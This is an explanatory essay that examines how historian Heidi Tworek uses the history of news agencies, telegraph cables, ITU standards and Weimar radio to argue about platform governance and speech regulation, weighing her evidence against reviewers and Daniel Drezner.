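# Heidi Tworek on what the history of communications teaches about governing platforms and AI

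## Tworek's use of history as evidence and the argument of News from Germany

Heidi Tworek is a historian of communications who uses the history of telegraph cables, news agencies and radio to argue about how democracies should govern the internet. According to the University of British Columbia's profile *Heidi Tworek*, she is Professor of History and Public Policy, holds a Canada Research Chair and directs the university's Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Her book *News from Germany: The Competition to Control World Communications, 1900–1945* (2019) won prizes from the Wiener Holocaust Library, the Business History Conference and the German Studies Association. Her curriculum vitae also lists many policy reports. In 2020 she and the writer Peter Pomerantsev led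 the drafting of a transatlantic working group's final report on content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions to remove, limit or keep what users post.

Most of this policy work falls under platform governance, meaning the public and private rules that bind companies such as Meta and Google and their users. Tworek contributes historical cases from before the internet. Their strength as evidence depends on how she uses them.

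### Patterns instead of rules

After 2016, when disinformation became a public worry, many commentators described social media as an unprecedented problem. Tworek entered the policy debate by questioning that claim. She recalled her reaction in an interview with Rennert (2022): "Not everything is unprecedented, let me give you some perspectives here." In an essay for general readers, she noted that commentators called the internet's power unprecedented both in 2012, when most of them praised it, and five years later, when most of them criticised it.

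Tworek bases her method on the historian Sam Haselby's distinction between history and "the past." History is everything that actually happened, while "the past" is the set of pieces that a society picks out of history to justify itself and its institutions. Comparisons between Donald Trump's use of Twitter and Joseph Goebbels's use of radio easily become "the past," because the speaker keeps the resemblance and drops everything else. Tworek wants policymakers to see the whole case, including the parts that serve no one's political aims.

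She also cautions that history is messy and often counterintuitive, and that it yields no simple lesson that holds regardless of context. She values it for the long view and better questions it offers. She has not always put this so modestly. She offered legislators five "lessons" in 2019, then called the same five points "patterns" when she reworked the talk as a book chapter.

"Patterns" is the better word, because a single case supports only some kinds of claim. It can refute the claim that something has never happened before, or show that a well-meant rule can backfire, but it can't show a legislator how often such rules backfire. Every reader also comes to the case of Germany between 1900 and 1945 already knowing how it ended. Tworek also uses history more directly, through path dependency, the way early choices about a system narrow the choices open later. Where today's internet cables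 follow the routes of Victorian telegraph cables, the earlier network helped to cause the present one, so the argument doesn't depend on an analogy between them.

Tworek does grant that some things are new: the scale of the internet, the microtargeting of small groups, the detailed surveillance of users and the worldwide dominance of American platforms. In the spoken version of her testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, she added machine learning.

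### The five patterns

That testimony went to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of legislators from several countries. It came together in 2018 after Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee. The group met in Ottawa in May 2019 with members from Canada and ten other countries, and Zuckerberg again stayed away. Tworek spoke on a panel that included Shoshana Zuboff, the critic of "surveillance capitalism", and the journalist Maria Ressa, as the House of Commons of Canada's transcript *ETHI Committee Meeting* records. Her written text, *Tworek witness statement International Grand Committee* (2019), makes five points:

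- Disinformation is a problem of international relations, so many of its remedies lie in foreign policy.
- Physical infrastructure, such as cables, makes information warfare possible.
- Business structures often matter more than individual pieces of content.
- Regulatory institutions must be robust enough to stay safe if an anti-democratic government inherits them, which she calls democracy-proofing.
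- Solutions must address the social divisions that people exploit on social media.

Two months later she published the CIGI essay *Looking to History for Lessons on Platform Governance*, one of three she wrote for the institute that month. The historical material behind the first and third points comes mostly from *News from Germany*.

### How three agencies came to supply the world's news

A news agency gathers news and sells it to many newspapers or broadcasters. Three agencies dominated the international trade from the mid-nineteenth century: Agence Havas in France (founded in the early 1830s), Wolff's Telegraphisches Bureau in Germany (1849) and Reuters in Britain (1851). Marginal Revolution's *The Competition to Control World Communications, 1900-1945* (2019) explains in its notes on the book that the trade had very high fixed costs. An agency had to keep correspondents abroad and pay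 for expensive telegrams. A telegram from Cairo cost the same whether one newspaper printed it or five hundred did, so an agency with many customers could charge each newspaper far less than its own correspondent would have cost, and few agencies could survive.

The survivors then agreed not to compete. Nelson's *Breaking News*, a 2020 chapter-by-chapter review of the book, describes how the cartel worked. Each agency collected news in its own territory. Reuters had the British Empire; Havas had the French colonies, Spain and South America; Wolff had much of continental Europe and Germany's smaller empire. The three pooled their news, and each had the exclusive right to sell from the pool in its own territory. The American Associated Press joined later. A Leipzig newspaper would therefore get news from Bombay through Wolff, which got it from Reuters. Tworek calls this a bottleneck, meaning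 a point in the supply of information that a few firms control and most news must pass through.

Britain's lead in submarine cables made Reuters the senior partner and left Wolff third. For decades this did not trouble German leaders. In the 1860s and 1870s, Otto von Bismarck was busy unifying Germany and then securing its position in Europe. He tried to influence journalists in London, Paris and Berlin, and he made sure Germany had its own semi-official agency. He did not mind that British and French firms gathered most of the news from outside Europe, even the news Wolff sold to Germans.

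From the 1890s politicians and business owners became much more concerned about the cartel because Germany now aimed to be an imperial and global power, and people with that ambition thought the cartel confined the country. The service itself had not become worse. Out of this concern grew what Tworek calls the "news consensus". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Power of the News Media in Germany and Beyond* (2019) explains the term as a belief, common among German elites, that control of news could serve geopolitical, economic and cultural ends. Elites focused on agencies because so much news passed through them, and because people at the time tended to assume that readers believed what they read. The abstract of Tworek's dissertation, *Magic Connections*, already gives the agencies' business model as the first of two reasons for this focus.

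The First World War led Germany to act on this belief. Britain cut Germany's submarine cables at the start of the war, and German officials concluded they needed a wireless network that no enemy could cut. After the defeat, many Germans thought they had also lost a war of words, and the effort continued under the Weimar Republic. The Foreign Office fostered Eildienst, a wireless service for financial news, partly to get around the restrictions of the Versailles treaty. It also secretly paid the salary of Ernst von Ritgen, a press officer in Istanbul who used Wolff as cover while placing German news in Turkish papers. German news broadcasts never reached the city reliably, as Nelson notes, so the work required someone there. The Nazis kept the contracts and technology they inherited. By the end of the Second World War, the agency Transocean was sending news by radio as far as Mexico and Brazil,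 with more hours in Spanish than in any other foreign language.

### Disinformation as foreign policy

Tworek bases her claim that disinformation is a problem of international relations on this sequence of events. Information warfare here means a state's use of news and communications networks to gain power over other states. Germany took it up when its aims abroad changed, although the cartel was working much as before, and continued it as a monarchy, a republic and a dictatorship. Since the policy survived two changes of regime, it is reasonable to look for its cause in Germany's position among other states.

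Wireless telegraphy arrived around the turn of the century and gave Germany its first realistic way to bypass British cables. Foreign ambition explains why German officials wanted their own news network, and the new technology helps explain why they thought they could have one. Balbi (2021), in his review of *News from Germany*, regards the continuity of German thinking across the three regimes as an important thesis of the book but finds it vaguely determinist in tone. Some of the book's material works against that tendency. When right-wing forces attempted a coup in 1920, known as the Kapp Putsch, the Wolff news agency gave in to them, and much of the centre and left stopped trusting it. Germans still believed in the power of news agencies but disagreed bitterly about which agency should have it.

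In Ottawa Tworek also generalised that countries which feel encircled or internationally weak may turn to communications to project strength, as Germany once did and Russia does now. Her own examples suggest that this is too narrow, because strong states fight over information too. The United States was neither weak nor encircled, yet "psychological warfare" was a key concept for the CIA during the Cold War, and by 2000 an American military handbook listed information beside diplomacy, force and economic power as an instrument of the state. Weakness may still explain why a government resents the existing order of news.

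The argument implies that closing fake accounts does not remove the motive for opening them, so governments must deal with the foreign policy reasons behind a campaign. This advice is sound but incomplete. Imperial Germany wanted parity with Britain, and it is hard to imagine a concession on news that would have satisfied it. A government can understand a rival's motive and still be unable to remove it. Some falsehood also has no foreign policy motive, since people fake news for money, a category that Tworek and the journalism scholar John Maxwell Hamilton treat separately. In her spoken testimony, Tworek said that disinformation is "also" an international relations problem, a claim that is much easier to defend because it leaves room for other causes.

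### Hugenberg and the hidden owner

Tworek's main example of why business structures matter is Alfred Hugenberg, who moved from local administration into heavy industry in the Ruhr and began to build a media empire shortly before 1914. He borrowed vertical integration, which means owning every stage of production, from industry. He bought the Scherl publishing house, with its Berlin newspapers and popular magazines, in 1916 and founded an advertising agency in 1917. He also owned several paper companies, and in 1927 he acquired UFA, which made films and the newsreels that ran before them.

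Hugenberg's news agency, the Telegraph Union, was the part of his empire that mattered most for newspapers he didn't own. By Tworek's figures, 90 percent of German newspapers in 1926 had no correspondent abroad or even in Berlin, and got all their national and international news from agencies and syndicates. Many were also short of money because of hyperinflation and the price of paper. Hugenberg's companies offered small papers subsidies if they subscribed to his agency, and profits from his other firms covered the agency's losses. From 1920, the agency's contracts required every editor to campaign for Germany's reconstruction "on a national basis", without ties to any party.

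Hugenberg deliberately kept his agency free of party ties because he thought readers would drop a paper that openly pushed one party. The agency instead gave its news a general nationalist and antisocialist slant. Provincial papers that considered themselves non-partisan printed it, often without noticing the slant. Nelson contrasts the agency with Wolff, which had to satisfy both the government that supported it and commercial customers who wanted accurate reports. Hugenberg's Telegraph Union did not need to please customers to survive, and it put the interests of German industrialists before accuracy. The book follows one of its false reports as it spread from paper to paper. Tworek argues that such episodes wore down confidence that newspapers could report the truth at all.

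The 90 percent figure counts newspapers, not readers, and the large city papers that kept their own correspondents had far more readers than a small-town daily. It also measures dependence on all agencies, including Wolff, not Hugenberg's share alone. It does show how few channels a supplier needed to reach the provincial press.

On whether any of this won votes, Tworek writes that the German National People's Party (DNVP), which Hugenberg led from October 1928, lost half its support between 1928 and 1933, falling from 14 to 7 percent. Official election results for the Reichstag, the national parliament, confirm the scale of the loss but show that it happened earlier.

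| Reichstag election | DNVP vote (%) | Nazi vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| September 1930 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| July 1932 | 5.9 | 37.3 |
| November 1932 | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| March 1933 | 8.0 | 43.9 |

The party's share of the vote had halved by September 1930. It then fell further before recovering slightly to 8 percent in March 1933, when the party ran as part of a nationalist alliance in an election the Nazis had already made unfree. Hugenberg's leadership contributed to the decline, because moderate conservatives left the party rather than follow him.

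These numbers show that a man who controls the news does not automatically win votes. They are weaker evidence about Tworek's subtler claim, that his agency split the shared supply of news and unintentionally made the Nazis' rise easier. The combined vote of the two parties rose from about 17 percent in 1928 to 43 percent in July 1932, which fits her account. But the Depression could also explain the increase, and Tworek herself treats the economic crisis, the aftermath of the war and the scheming of elites as essential causes. National vote totals cannot separate the influence of newspapers from the effect of unemployment.

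### From news agencies to platforms

The podcast EU Scream, summarizing an interview with Tworek, lists among her core arguments that the power of the old news agencies is comparable with that of Google, Facebook and Twitter. Her reasoning can be summarized as follows. A few firms stand between the public and most of its news. Newspapers once depended on news agencies, as users now depend on platforms, because the alternatives cost too much or reach too few people. Readers mostly cannot see how their news is selected. A rule about one false report or one viral post changes none of this, so regulators should begin with the business structures.

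Tworek's evidence for the present day is uneven. To show concentration, she notes that five technology companies made up about a seventh of the value of the American stock market, but this measures wealth and only indirectly control over news. She has better evidence that the selection of news is hidden. In a 2018 survey, only 29 percent of Americans or Britons understood that an algorithm arranges the Facebook news feed, and even in Finland, the best-informed country, the figure was 39 percent.

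The two cases differ most in what the firms do. Agencies chose and wrote the news, while platforms mostly rank what other people post. Tworek herself says the main aim of the ranking is to keep users engaged, whether with extremism or with cat videos. Hugenberg paid for his political purpose out of other profits, but a platform that ranks for engagement makes its money from the ranking and needs no political purpose. His career is therefore poor evidence about what such a company will do. Tworek also draws a closer modern parallel with Hungary, where nearly 500 media companies passed in November 2018 to a foundation under a publisher close to the prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

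News agencies also sold their reports to editors, who could cut, check or discard them. Many provincial editors lacked the time or staff to do so, but a platform has no editor at all between its ranking system and its users. The two kinds of firm also grew large for different reasons. There were few agencies because telegrams were expensive, whereas there are few platforms largely because each additional user makes a network more attractive to the next. Cheaper telegrams would have let more agencies enter the market, but no change that simple would break up a social network.

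These differences weaken the analogy more than they weaken her conclusion. If harmful posts spread because the ranking rewards whatever holds attention, removing them one at a time leaves that reward in place, whether or not Facebook resembles Reuters. The history adds a warning that ownership and funding can shape the news without anyone ordering a particular story. Individual posts still matter, since a threat against a named person needs a decision that day, whatever happens to the company's business model. Tworek's wording allows for this, as she says that structures are "often" more crucial. Her minimum request in Ottawa was a modest one, for greater transparency about how the algorithms and platforms actually function.

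### The scholarly reception

Historians and media scholars have discussed the book in two roundtables, and Tworek responded in each. *H-Diplo Roundtable XXI-28 on Tworek. News from Germany* (Tworek, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) includes contributions from David Ciarlo, Douglas Craig, Kate Lacey and Sarah Panzer, and the journal *Media History* ran the second roundtable in 2024. Reviewers agree on the quality of the research. Nelson counts at least nineteen archives in seven countries. Lemberg (2024), in her review *News from Germany*, values the book for challenging the idea that media can stand apart from political, economic and military power.

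Balbi observes that *News from Germany* is a book about journalism that does not examine newspapers and their stories. Its sources come from ministries and companies because Tworek wants to explain the institutions that put a headline on the front page. These records contain excellent evidence of what officials hoped news would do, but much less about what readers made of it.

Nelson criticizes Tworek's treatment of empire. Lemberg writes of a persistent German "perception" of being squeezed out by the British, and Nelson thinks Tworek sometimes seems to share this perception when she should be examining it. Germany had colonies in Africa and the Pacific before 1914 and a substantial network serving them. German complaints of exclusion would have sounded odd to people living under that network. The same objection could apply to a debate about platforms conducted only by Americans and Europeans,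 and Tworek's later work partly addresses it. She told Rennert that platform regulation "isn't just a North American/European question", and in 2026 she published, with Nanjala Nyabola and Taylor Owen, a collection on regulating technology companies beyond the transatlantic world.

The reviewers also disagree about whether German news had much effect. Tworek holds that officials overestimated it, and Stuttaford (2019), in *Agencies of disruption*, accordingly reads the book as a corrective to present-day hysteria about fake news. From the 1910s and 1920s, however, journalists and officials in Latin America, Africa and Asia complained that the cartel's money and technology stifled their own agencies, and Nelson finds those complaints hard to reconcile with a story of German failure. The two positions may be less opposed than they look, because Tworek doubts that German news persuaded people,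 while the complaints are about who could enter the market. Wolff could fail to make anyone in Buenos Aires admire Germany and still belong to a cartel that kept an Argentine agency from selling its own news abroad. The complaints also support Tworek's own case for looking at business structures first.

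## Cables, technical standards and the limits of global rules

News agencies relied on submarine telegraph cables owned by other companies. Those companies decided which places could send news quickly and at what price, so Tworek's argument about business structures also applies to the cables. She made that case in two essays for CIGI, *Internet Governance Can't Be Divorced from Infrastructure Governance* (2019) and *The Path Dependency of Infrastructure* (2022).

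### Why the cables followed trade

The first submarine cable joined Britain and France in 1851, and a lasting transatlantic cable followed in 1866. The largest cable business, the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies of London, laid lines where merchants already traded, because those merchants would pay for telegrams at once. Its managing director, James Anderson, opposed a cable from the Cape of Good Hope to Australia via Mauritius, saying his companies had no interest in places with "not even a sandbank on which to catch fish." New cables therefore mostly strengthened existing connections.

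Cable executives also assumed that few people would ever want to send an international telegram. In the first decades, only about ninety businesses used the transatlantic cables regularly, alongside governments and the press. The British MP Henniker Heaton campaigned for a penny rate within the Empire, to match the penny post. The companies successfully argued that their business was a natural monopoly that could survive only on high prices and few messages.

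This system served Africa poorly. Lines ran along the African coasts, but far fewer than crossed the Atlantic. The companies expected fewer rich customers there than in the white dominions, and racist beliefs about Africans' capacity to communicate reinforced that judgement.

In 1902 Britain completed the All-Red Route, named after the colour of the Empire on maps. It let the British send a message around the world through imperial territory alone. In Africa it landed only in South Africa. The route was built for security as well as trade. The governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand paid for its last link, across the Pacific, because they wanted a line that no foreign power could interfere with.

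Before the 1890s most governments treated cables as neutral carriers. As Britain and Germany became rivals, officials began to fear that an enemy would read, censor or cut their messages. Their fears came true in the First World War. Britain cut Germany's cables, and between May 1915 and April 1917 the German navy retaliated by cutting every cable from Britain except those across the Atlantic. Engineers on shore located a break by measuring the cable's electrical resistance, which rises with the length of unbroken wire. German crews sometimes used a rheostat, an adjustable resistor, to give a false reading and send the repair ship to the wrong place.

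### Who owns the cables now

Fibre-optic cables carry between 95 and 99 percent of international data, and until recently they followed much the same routes as telegraph cables. According to Tworek, this was because companies saved money by using seabed that earlier crews had explored, and because they preferred routes with proven customers. She concludes that internet governance has to include the cables and their owners, some of which are the platform companies.

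Her main example is Equiano, a cable that Google paid for in full. It runs from Portugal to South Africa, with landings in Togo, Nigeria, Namibia and St Helena, and reached Cape Town in August 2022, according to African Insider's *Fast lanes*. Google named it after Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved eighteenth-century writer who campaigned for abolition. Tworek sees an irony in a Western company using his name for a cable that gives it control over African communications and lands in the same country as the All-Red Route. The researchers Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane object that the cable also follows the routes of the slave trade, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *New research proposed undersea cables in Africa exemplify digital colonialism*.

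Anderson waited for customers who could pay for telegrams, but a Google executive told Quartz that the company was investing "ahead of financial returns" to help build the African market. Google earns money from online services, so it gains when more people come online. A platform company may therefore connect places that a Victorian cable company would have ignored, though it still chooses where the cable lands.

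A little over a third of people in Africa were online in 2025, by the ITU's estimate, against about three quarters of people worldwide. Platform companies now build whole cables for themselves, an important change in ownership. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that Meta's Waterworth, planned as the longest cable in the world, will belong to Meta alone and mainly carry its own traffic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are investing too, and companies plan around 60 new cables up to 2027. Meta is also paying the largest share of 2Africa, a cable around the continent that one of its executives told The Dial would cost about $1 billion. By owning cables as well as the platforms that use them, these companies are practicing vertical integration, the strategy Hugenberg borrowed from heavy industry.

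The two Meta cables are mixed evidence for path dependency. A map in RESET's *Beneath the Surface*, printed beside an interview with Mwema, shows 2Africa following the old telegraph paths. Waterworth leaves the established routes and bypasses both Europe and China. New routes cost more than established ones, but a company with enough traffic of its own can afford them.

Networks with few cables are also easier to disrupt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how faults in several West African cables disrupted the internet in 2024, as did cuts to two East African cables a few months later. It recommends building more spare routes and harmonising African governments' rules nationally and regionally. No policy on what people may post would have kept those countries online, which is a good practical argument for Tworek's wider view of internet governance.

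In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) identifies six strategies by which states control the internet through its physical and technical structure. One is to subsidise new connections that bypass points in the network they do not trust. Germany did much the same when it built a wireless network to avoid British cables.

Tworek has since widened this argument beyond cables. She edited *Worldmaking Projects and the Infrastructural Nexus* (2026) with the political scientist Mathias Albert and the sociologist Tobias Werron. The book grew out of a research group at Bielefeld University. Scholars usually describe world politics as a succession of political orders. According to the university's Zentrum für interdisziplinäre Forschung, the group asked how communications infrastructure also helps to make and remake world politics. Tworek and the historian Diana Lemberg contributed a chapter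 on air and outer space.

### What the ITU could standardise

European states built their telegraph networks separately, with different equipment, procedures and prices. In 1865 representatives of 20 states met in Paris for two and a half months and founded the International Telegraph Union (ITU). They adopted common regulations that covered tariffs as well as technology, according to the ITU's own history, *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*. The union added telephone rules in 1885 and today has 194 member countries.

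In their introduction to a 2015 special issue of the *Journal of Policy History*, Tworek and the historian Simone Müller conclude from this record that international bodies have coordinated technical standards far more successfully than they have regulated content or users. They add that the standards have lasted because communications infrastructure is highly path-dependent. They see later arguments about internet governance as a continuation of this split between coordinating technology and regulating information.

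Countries have a strong interest in a common telegraph standard because they can't exchange messages directly with their neighbours if their equipment is incompatible. They have much less reason to give up their own censorship laws, since they can still exchange messages while keeping them.

The ITU's technical work succeeded most where member governments owned the networks. The union had little authority over private submarine cables or American landlines, and Balbi and Fickers, in their *Introduction* to a history of the ITU, say it basically failed to regulate the cables between Europe and its African colonies. Private companies own today's platforms and many of the cables, so a body of governments modelled on the early ITU would face the conditions in which the ITU was weakest.

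### The universal telegraph code

Telegraph companies charged by the word, so businesses used codes in which a short word stood for a longer phrase. A merchant might send one word that his partner would look up and read as "sell the cotton at today's price". From the 1870s, ITU delegates also tried to agree on a code system that would work for all languages.

Delegates considered lists of standard code words and, in the early 1900s, a system of approved syllables that senders could join into words telegraph clerks could pronounce. If the list contained "ba", "lo" and "mi", for example, then "balomi" would be a valid code word. The syllables came only from Latin and the Romance and Germanic languages. Some delegates said other languages had no pronounceable syllables, and a French representative offered a Polish tongue-twister as proof: "Chrząszcz brzmi w trzcinie", or "the beetle buzzes in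 the reed".

Tworek calls this reasoning absurd, since Polish speakers can obviously pronounce Polish. Poland was not an independent state until 1918, and it had no delegation in the ITU to object when the syllable code was proposed. Speakers of languages that do not use the Roman alphabet were worse off, because every proposal excluded them.

In 1928 the ITU gave up trying to control which codes senders used and required only that code words have no more than five letters. Delegates could agree on this rule because a clerk in any country could count the letters in a word without knowing what it meant or how to pronounce it.

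### Votes and sovereignty

Membership rules determined whose objections counted. Tworek's chapter in Balbi and Fickers's edited history of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) concerns the 1932 Madrid conference, where delegates created the union to cover radio as well as telegraphy. Colonial powers had gained extra votes because some of their colonies counted as members. Delegates argued over those votes and over whether territories without sovereignty should have a vote. Sovereignty became the test only after 1945. As colonies became independent, developing countries gained a majority, and the political scientist George Codding notes that they were willing to use it.

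Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States promoted in the 1960s, instead gave each country votes in proportion to its use of international telecommunications. This made the United States, the heaviest user, dominant. Both bodies set technical standards, but the other body's voting rule favoured the many states with little traffic. The historian Frank Beyersdorf, in the special issue that Tworek and Müller edited, adds that calling a standard "technical" was itself a political act, because it hid the interests behind the standard. Supporters of the syllable code, for example, presented a preference for their own languages as a fact about pronunciation.

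### The case against global content rules

Tworek applied this history to social media in a 2021 essay for the Brookings Institution, *History explains why global content moderation cannot work*. Her argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people accept as legitimate speech depends on their language, law and local history.
2. Earlier attempts at universal standards excluded many people and failed.
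3. Platforms are attempting universal standards again, and start from American norms.
4. Global content rules will therefore fail too.

To support the first premise, Tworek compares American and European censorship. The Comstock Act of 1873 barred "obscene, lewd, or lascivious" material from the American mail, which in practice included information about contraception and even some anatomy textbooks. Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer* was published in France in 1934, but the Supreme Court did not lift the American ban until 1964. European governments worried less about sex and more about incitement to violence, and after 1945 they added laws against hate speech. American companies' rules still follow the American pattern. Facebook began to write systematic rules in 2008 after a dispute about photographs of breastfeeding, and Instagram still removed pictures of women's nipples when Tworek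 was writing.

This evidence shows that norms differ between places and change over time. In 1905 George Bernard Shaw mocked the United States as a provincial country of censors, but a century later many people saw its defence of free speech as extreme. Since norms can change this much within one country, the differences between countries need not be permanent.

The second premise depends heavily on the telegraph code, which is an imperfect comparison. ITU delegates were trying to standardise how people wrote messages, and their proposals did not forbid any subject. The failure of those proposals is good evidence that a supposedly neutral rule can reflect the habits of the people who wrote it, but weaker evidence about whether countries can agree on what to prohibit.

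The ITU and a platform can also fail in different ways. The ITU could not create a universal code without its members' consent. Meta can impose one set of rules on billions of people without such consent, so its rules can fail only by producing bad decisions or by losing the acceptance of users and governments. As evidence of bad decisions, Tworek notes that Facebook's moderation did not stop people from using the platform to promote violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia. In May 2021 Instagram also deleted posts commemorating missing and murdered Indigenous women in Canada, then apologised.

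However, only some of these failures come from trying to have one rule for everyone. Tworek notes that companies often employ too few moderators for many users' languages. More moderators who read Burmese or Amharic would improve enforcement even if the rule stayed the same everywhere. Instagram attributed the Canadian deletions to a processing error.

Child sexual abuse imagery is the hardest case for her conclusion. Almost every country bans it, and more than 170 states have joined a United Nations protocol of 2000 that requires them to criminalise it. Platforms share digital fingerprints of known images, which let software recognise a copy whatever the language of the post. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 allows states to opt out of its provisions on realistic images that show no actual child. But the core of the ban is global and companies enforce it, so "cannot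 work" is too strong. Tworek's argument is much more convincing for hate speech, nudity and political insult, where a moderator has to know the context to apply the rule.

A further objection is that countries can share principles without making identical decisions. Chatham House's *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* proposes human rights as the basis for a global approach and warns that the alternative may be fragmented national internets. Under international human rights law, a restriction on speech must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and two countries can reach different conclusions about the same post. Tworek partly anticipates this objection. She notes that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, uses human rights law as a global framework, and she expects that local application will prove inevitable. The human rights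 approach can accept such local variation.

### Drezner and the cost of agreement

The political scientist Daniel Drezner is also pessimistic, but he reasons from the interests of powerful states. *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham* (Drezner 2022) starts from a coordination game in which two governments both gain from a common rule but each prefers its own. Suppose each government gains 3 from having a common rule but loses 1 if it has to adopt the other's. The government that gives way still gains 2 overall, so the two will probably agree and will bargain only over whose rule to use. If giving way means losing 5 instead, that government would end up 2 worse off, so it refuses and both keep their own laws.

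Drezner argues that this burden is too great for online speech. The American constitution protects categories of speech that other countries regulate, while China's definition of harmful content includes "smearing national heroes and martyrs". The governments of the largest markets have the most influence because multinational companies tend to adopt their rules, but these governments disagree with each other. He therefore expects a generation of "sham governance", in which governments sign token agreements with no means of enforcing them and make the real rules at home.

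His theory explains two facts better than Tworek's premises do. Countries can cooperate against child sexual abuse imagery because most of them already ban it and would have little to change. Technical standards, meanwhile, sometimes fail. Countries still use different electrical plugs because rebuilding their grids would cost far more than travellers spend on adapters. The states that met in 1865 also had different systems, but adapting them was worth the expense. How much a country must change seems to matter at least as much as whether the subject is technology or content.

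Drezner explains well why governments fail to agree on a rule, but Tworek's account has the advantage of explaining why a rule can go wrong after they agree. If the United States, the European Union and China somehow agreed on a speech code, Drezner's model would predict effective governance, even if poorer countries objected. He cites the rules against money laundering, which the G7 countries spread by persuasion and pressure. Tworek's history suggests that such a code would still misjudge speech in languages and places that its drafters did not know.

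### Four domains of platform governance

Shortly after the Brookings essay, Tworek began to argue for global platform governance. With the writer Nanjala Nyabola and the media scholar Taylor Owen she developed a framework in 2021 and 2022, and CIGI published 16 essays based on it. In *About the Series*, their introduction to a later Canadian collection, Tworek and Owen (2023) divide the subject into four linked domains:

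- **Content** covers problems such as hate speech, disinformation and violent extremism.
- **Data** includes privacy, Indigenous control of data and the question of what counts as public.
- **Competition** is about the size and market power of platform companies.
- **Infrastructure** includes communications networks, computing and energy, as well as the labour on which platforms depend.

The framework is compatible with the 2021 essay if "global" describes who takes part and how far the problems reach. Governments can cooperate on cables or data without adopting a shared definition of hate speech. The collection *Global Platform Governance: Regulating Big Tech beyond the Transatlantic* (Owen, Nyabola and Tworek, 2026), published in September, uses the same four domains. Its wider range of countries addresses a problem in the ITU's history, when a few European languages were treated as the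 world's languages.

Agreement is still difficult when the rules don't concern content. In 2000 the European Union and the United States made the Safe Harbor agreement, which let American companies transfer data about Europeans if they certified that they met European privacy standards. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the EU sought to renegotiate the agreement, and the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015. In competition policy, the EU passed its Digital Markets Act in 2022 without waiting for a global agreement. It could do so because companies cannot easily abandon such a large market. Drezner describes this kind of power, which most countries lack.

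The links between the domains may matter most for those smaller countries. A government whose market is too small to change Meta's speech rules can still set conditions before a Meta cable comes ashore. Mwema told RESET that Meta faced very little challenge when it built a cable around Africa. Governments would have a stronger position if they negotiated landing terms together, within the kind of regional rules the Carnegie Endowment recommends.

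## State control of content: Weimar radio and present-day speech law

If countries cannot agree on global rules for speech, they will keep making national ones, and each government must decide how much control to give itself. Tworek bases her warning about this choice on German radio between the world wars. She wrote about it for general readers in *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019), after comparing German, British and American radio policy in *The Savior of the Nation?* (2015).

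### How the German state came to control radio

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power or used it without the radio and the airplane. In Tworek's reading, the airplane helped them gain power, because Hitler flew to several rallies a day in 1932 and looked modern doing it. Radio helped them keep power after January 1933, because the state already controlled it. She therefore disagrees with the common use of Goebbels's claim as evidence that radio brought Hitler to power.

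Hans Bredow, the official in charge of radio under the Weimar Republic, hoped that education and entertainment would bring Germans together after the lost war. He wanted no politics on the air because he feared it would inflame an already tense country. Private companies ran the first stations. When they began to carry some news in the mid-1920s, Bredow and his colleagues worried that it could provoke uprisings.

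Weimar officials increased state supervision of radio. A reform in 1926 gave the postal ministry a majority stake in the national broadcasting company and set up committees to check each station's political content. A second reform in 1932 removed the remaining private shareholders and appointed government commissioners to oversee programmes. The broadcasting official Hans Bredow believed that state direction would keep democracy from failing. But when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his ministers took over a system that the government already controlled. The Nazis imprisoned Bredow, who helped rebuild radio in West Germany after the war.

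Tworek presents the reforms as well-meant attempts to protect democracy, a description that fits the 1926 reform better than the 1932 one. Franz von Papen's cabinet, which was behind the 1932 reform, ruled by presidential decree with almost no support in parliament. State supervision of radio had thus passed to an authoritarian government before Hitler took office. The story is less ironic than in Tworek's version, but it gives stronger support to her point about how quickly such powers can change hands.

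### Press bans and the boycott of Hugenberg's papers

Weimar officials also tried to restrain newspapers. A 1922 law to protect the republic allowed limits on press freedom in exceptional circumstances, and emergency decrees in 1931 let officials ban whole editions for seditious content. Between 1930 and 1932 they imposed 284 bans, 99 of them on Nazi papers and 77 on the Communist *Rote Fahne*.

Officials tried a milder method against Alfred Hugenberg, the nationalist media owner. In December 1929 the Prussian interior ministry stopped supplying official news to three of his Berlin papers because they attacked the government and the republic. Carl Severing, a Social Democratic interior minister, hoped that readers would turn to other papers. The finance ministry thought it "improbable" that anyone would change newspapers to get official announcements. Hugenberg went to court, and his papers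 began receiving official news again in 1932.

Tworek concludes that newspaper bans had no measurable effect on readership, though a banned edition still cost a paper sales and advertising. There is also reason to doubt that silencing a newspaper would have changed many votes. The historian Bernhard Fulda studied a small town whose only newspaper was right-wing. The paper told its readers how to vote in a referendum in the mid-1920s, and most of the town voted the other way.

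### The case for democracy-proofing

Tworek points out that media rules usually outlast the governments that write them. If a rule gives the state control over content, the next government inherits that control, along with the offices and staff that exercise it. Because that government may not be democratic, she argues that legislators should democracy-proof their rules, writing them so that they would do little harm under the worst plausible successor. She asks people who would trust Emmanuel Macron with a hate speech law whether they would also trust Marine Le Pen with it.

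An anti-democratic government with a majority can still repeal a careful law and pass a bad one. Democracy-proofing can only make abuse slower and more visible, because the government must then legislate in public instead of instructing an existing office.

The history of the German press shows how much that delay might matter. Most newspapers were privately owned, and the Nazis subdued them too, but doing so took more time, violence and money than taking over the radio. A decree of 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, suspended press freedom, and the authorities shut down the Communist and Social Democratic papers. In October a new law made journalists register with the state and excluded Jews from the profession. Over the following years the Nazi party's publishing house bought up many of its competitors.

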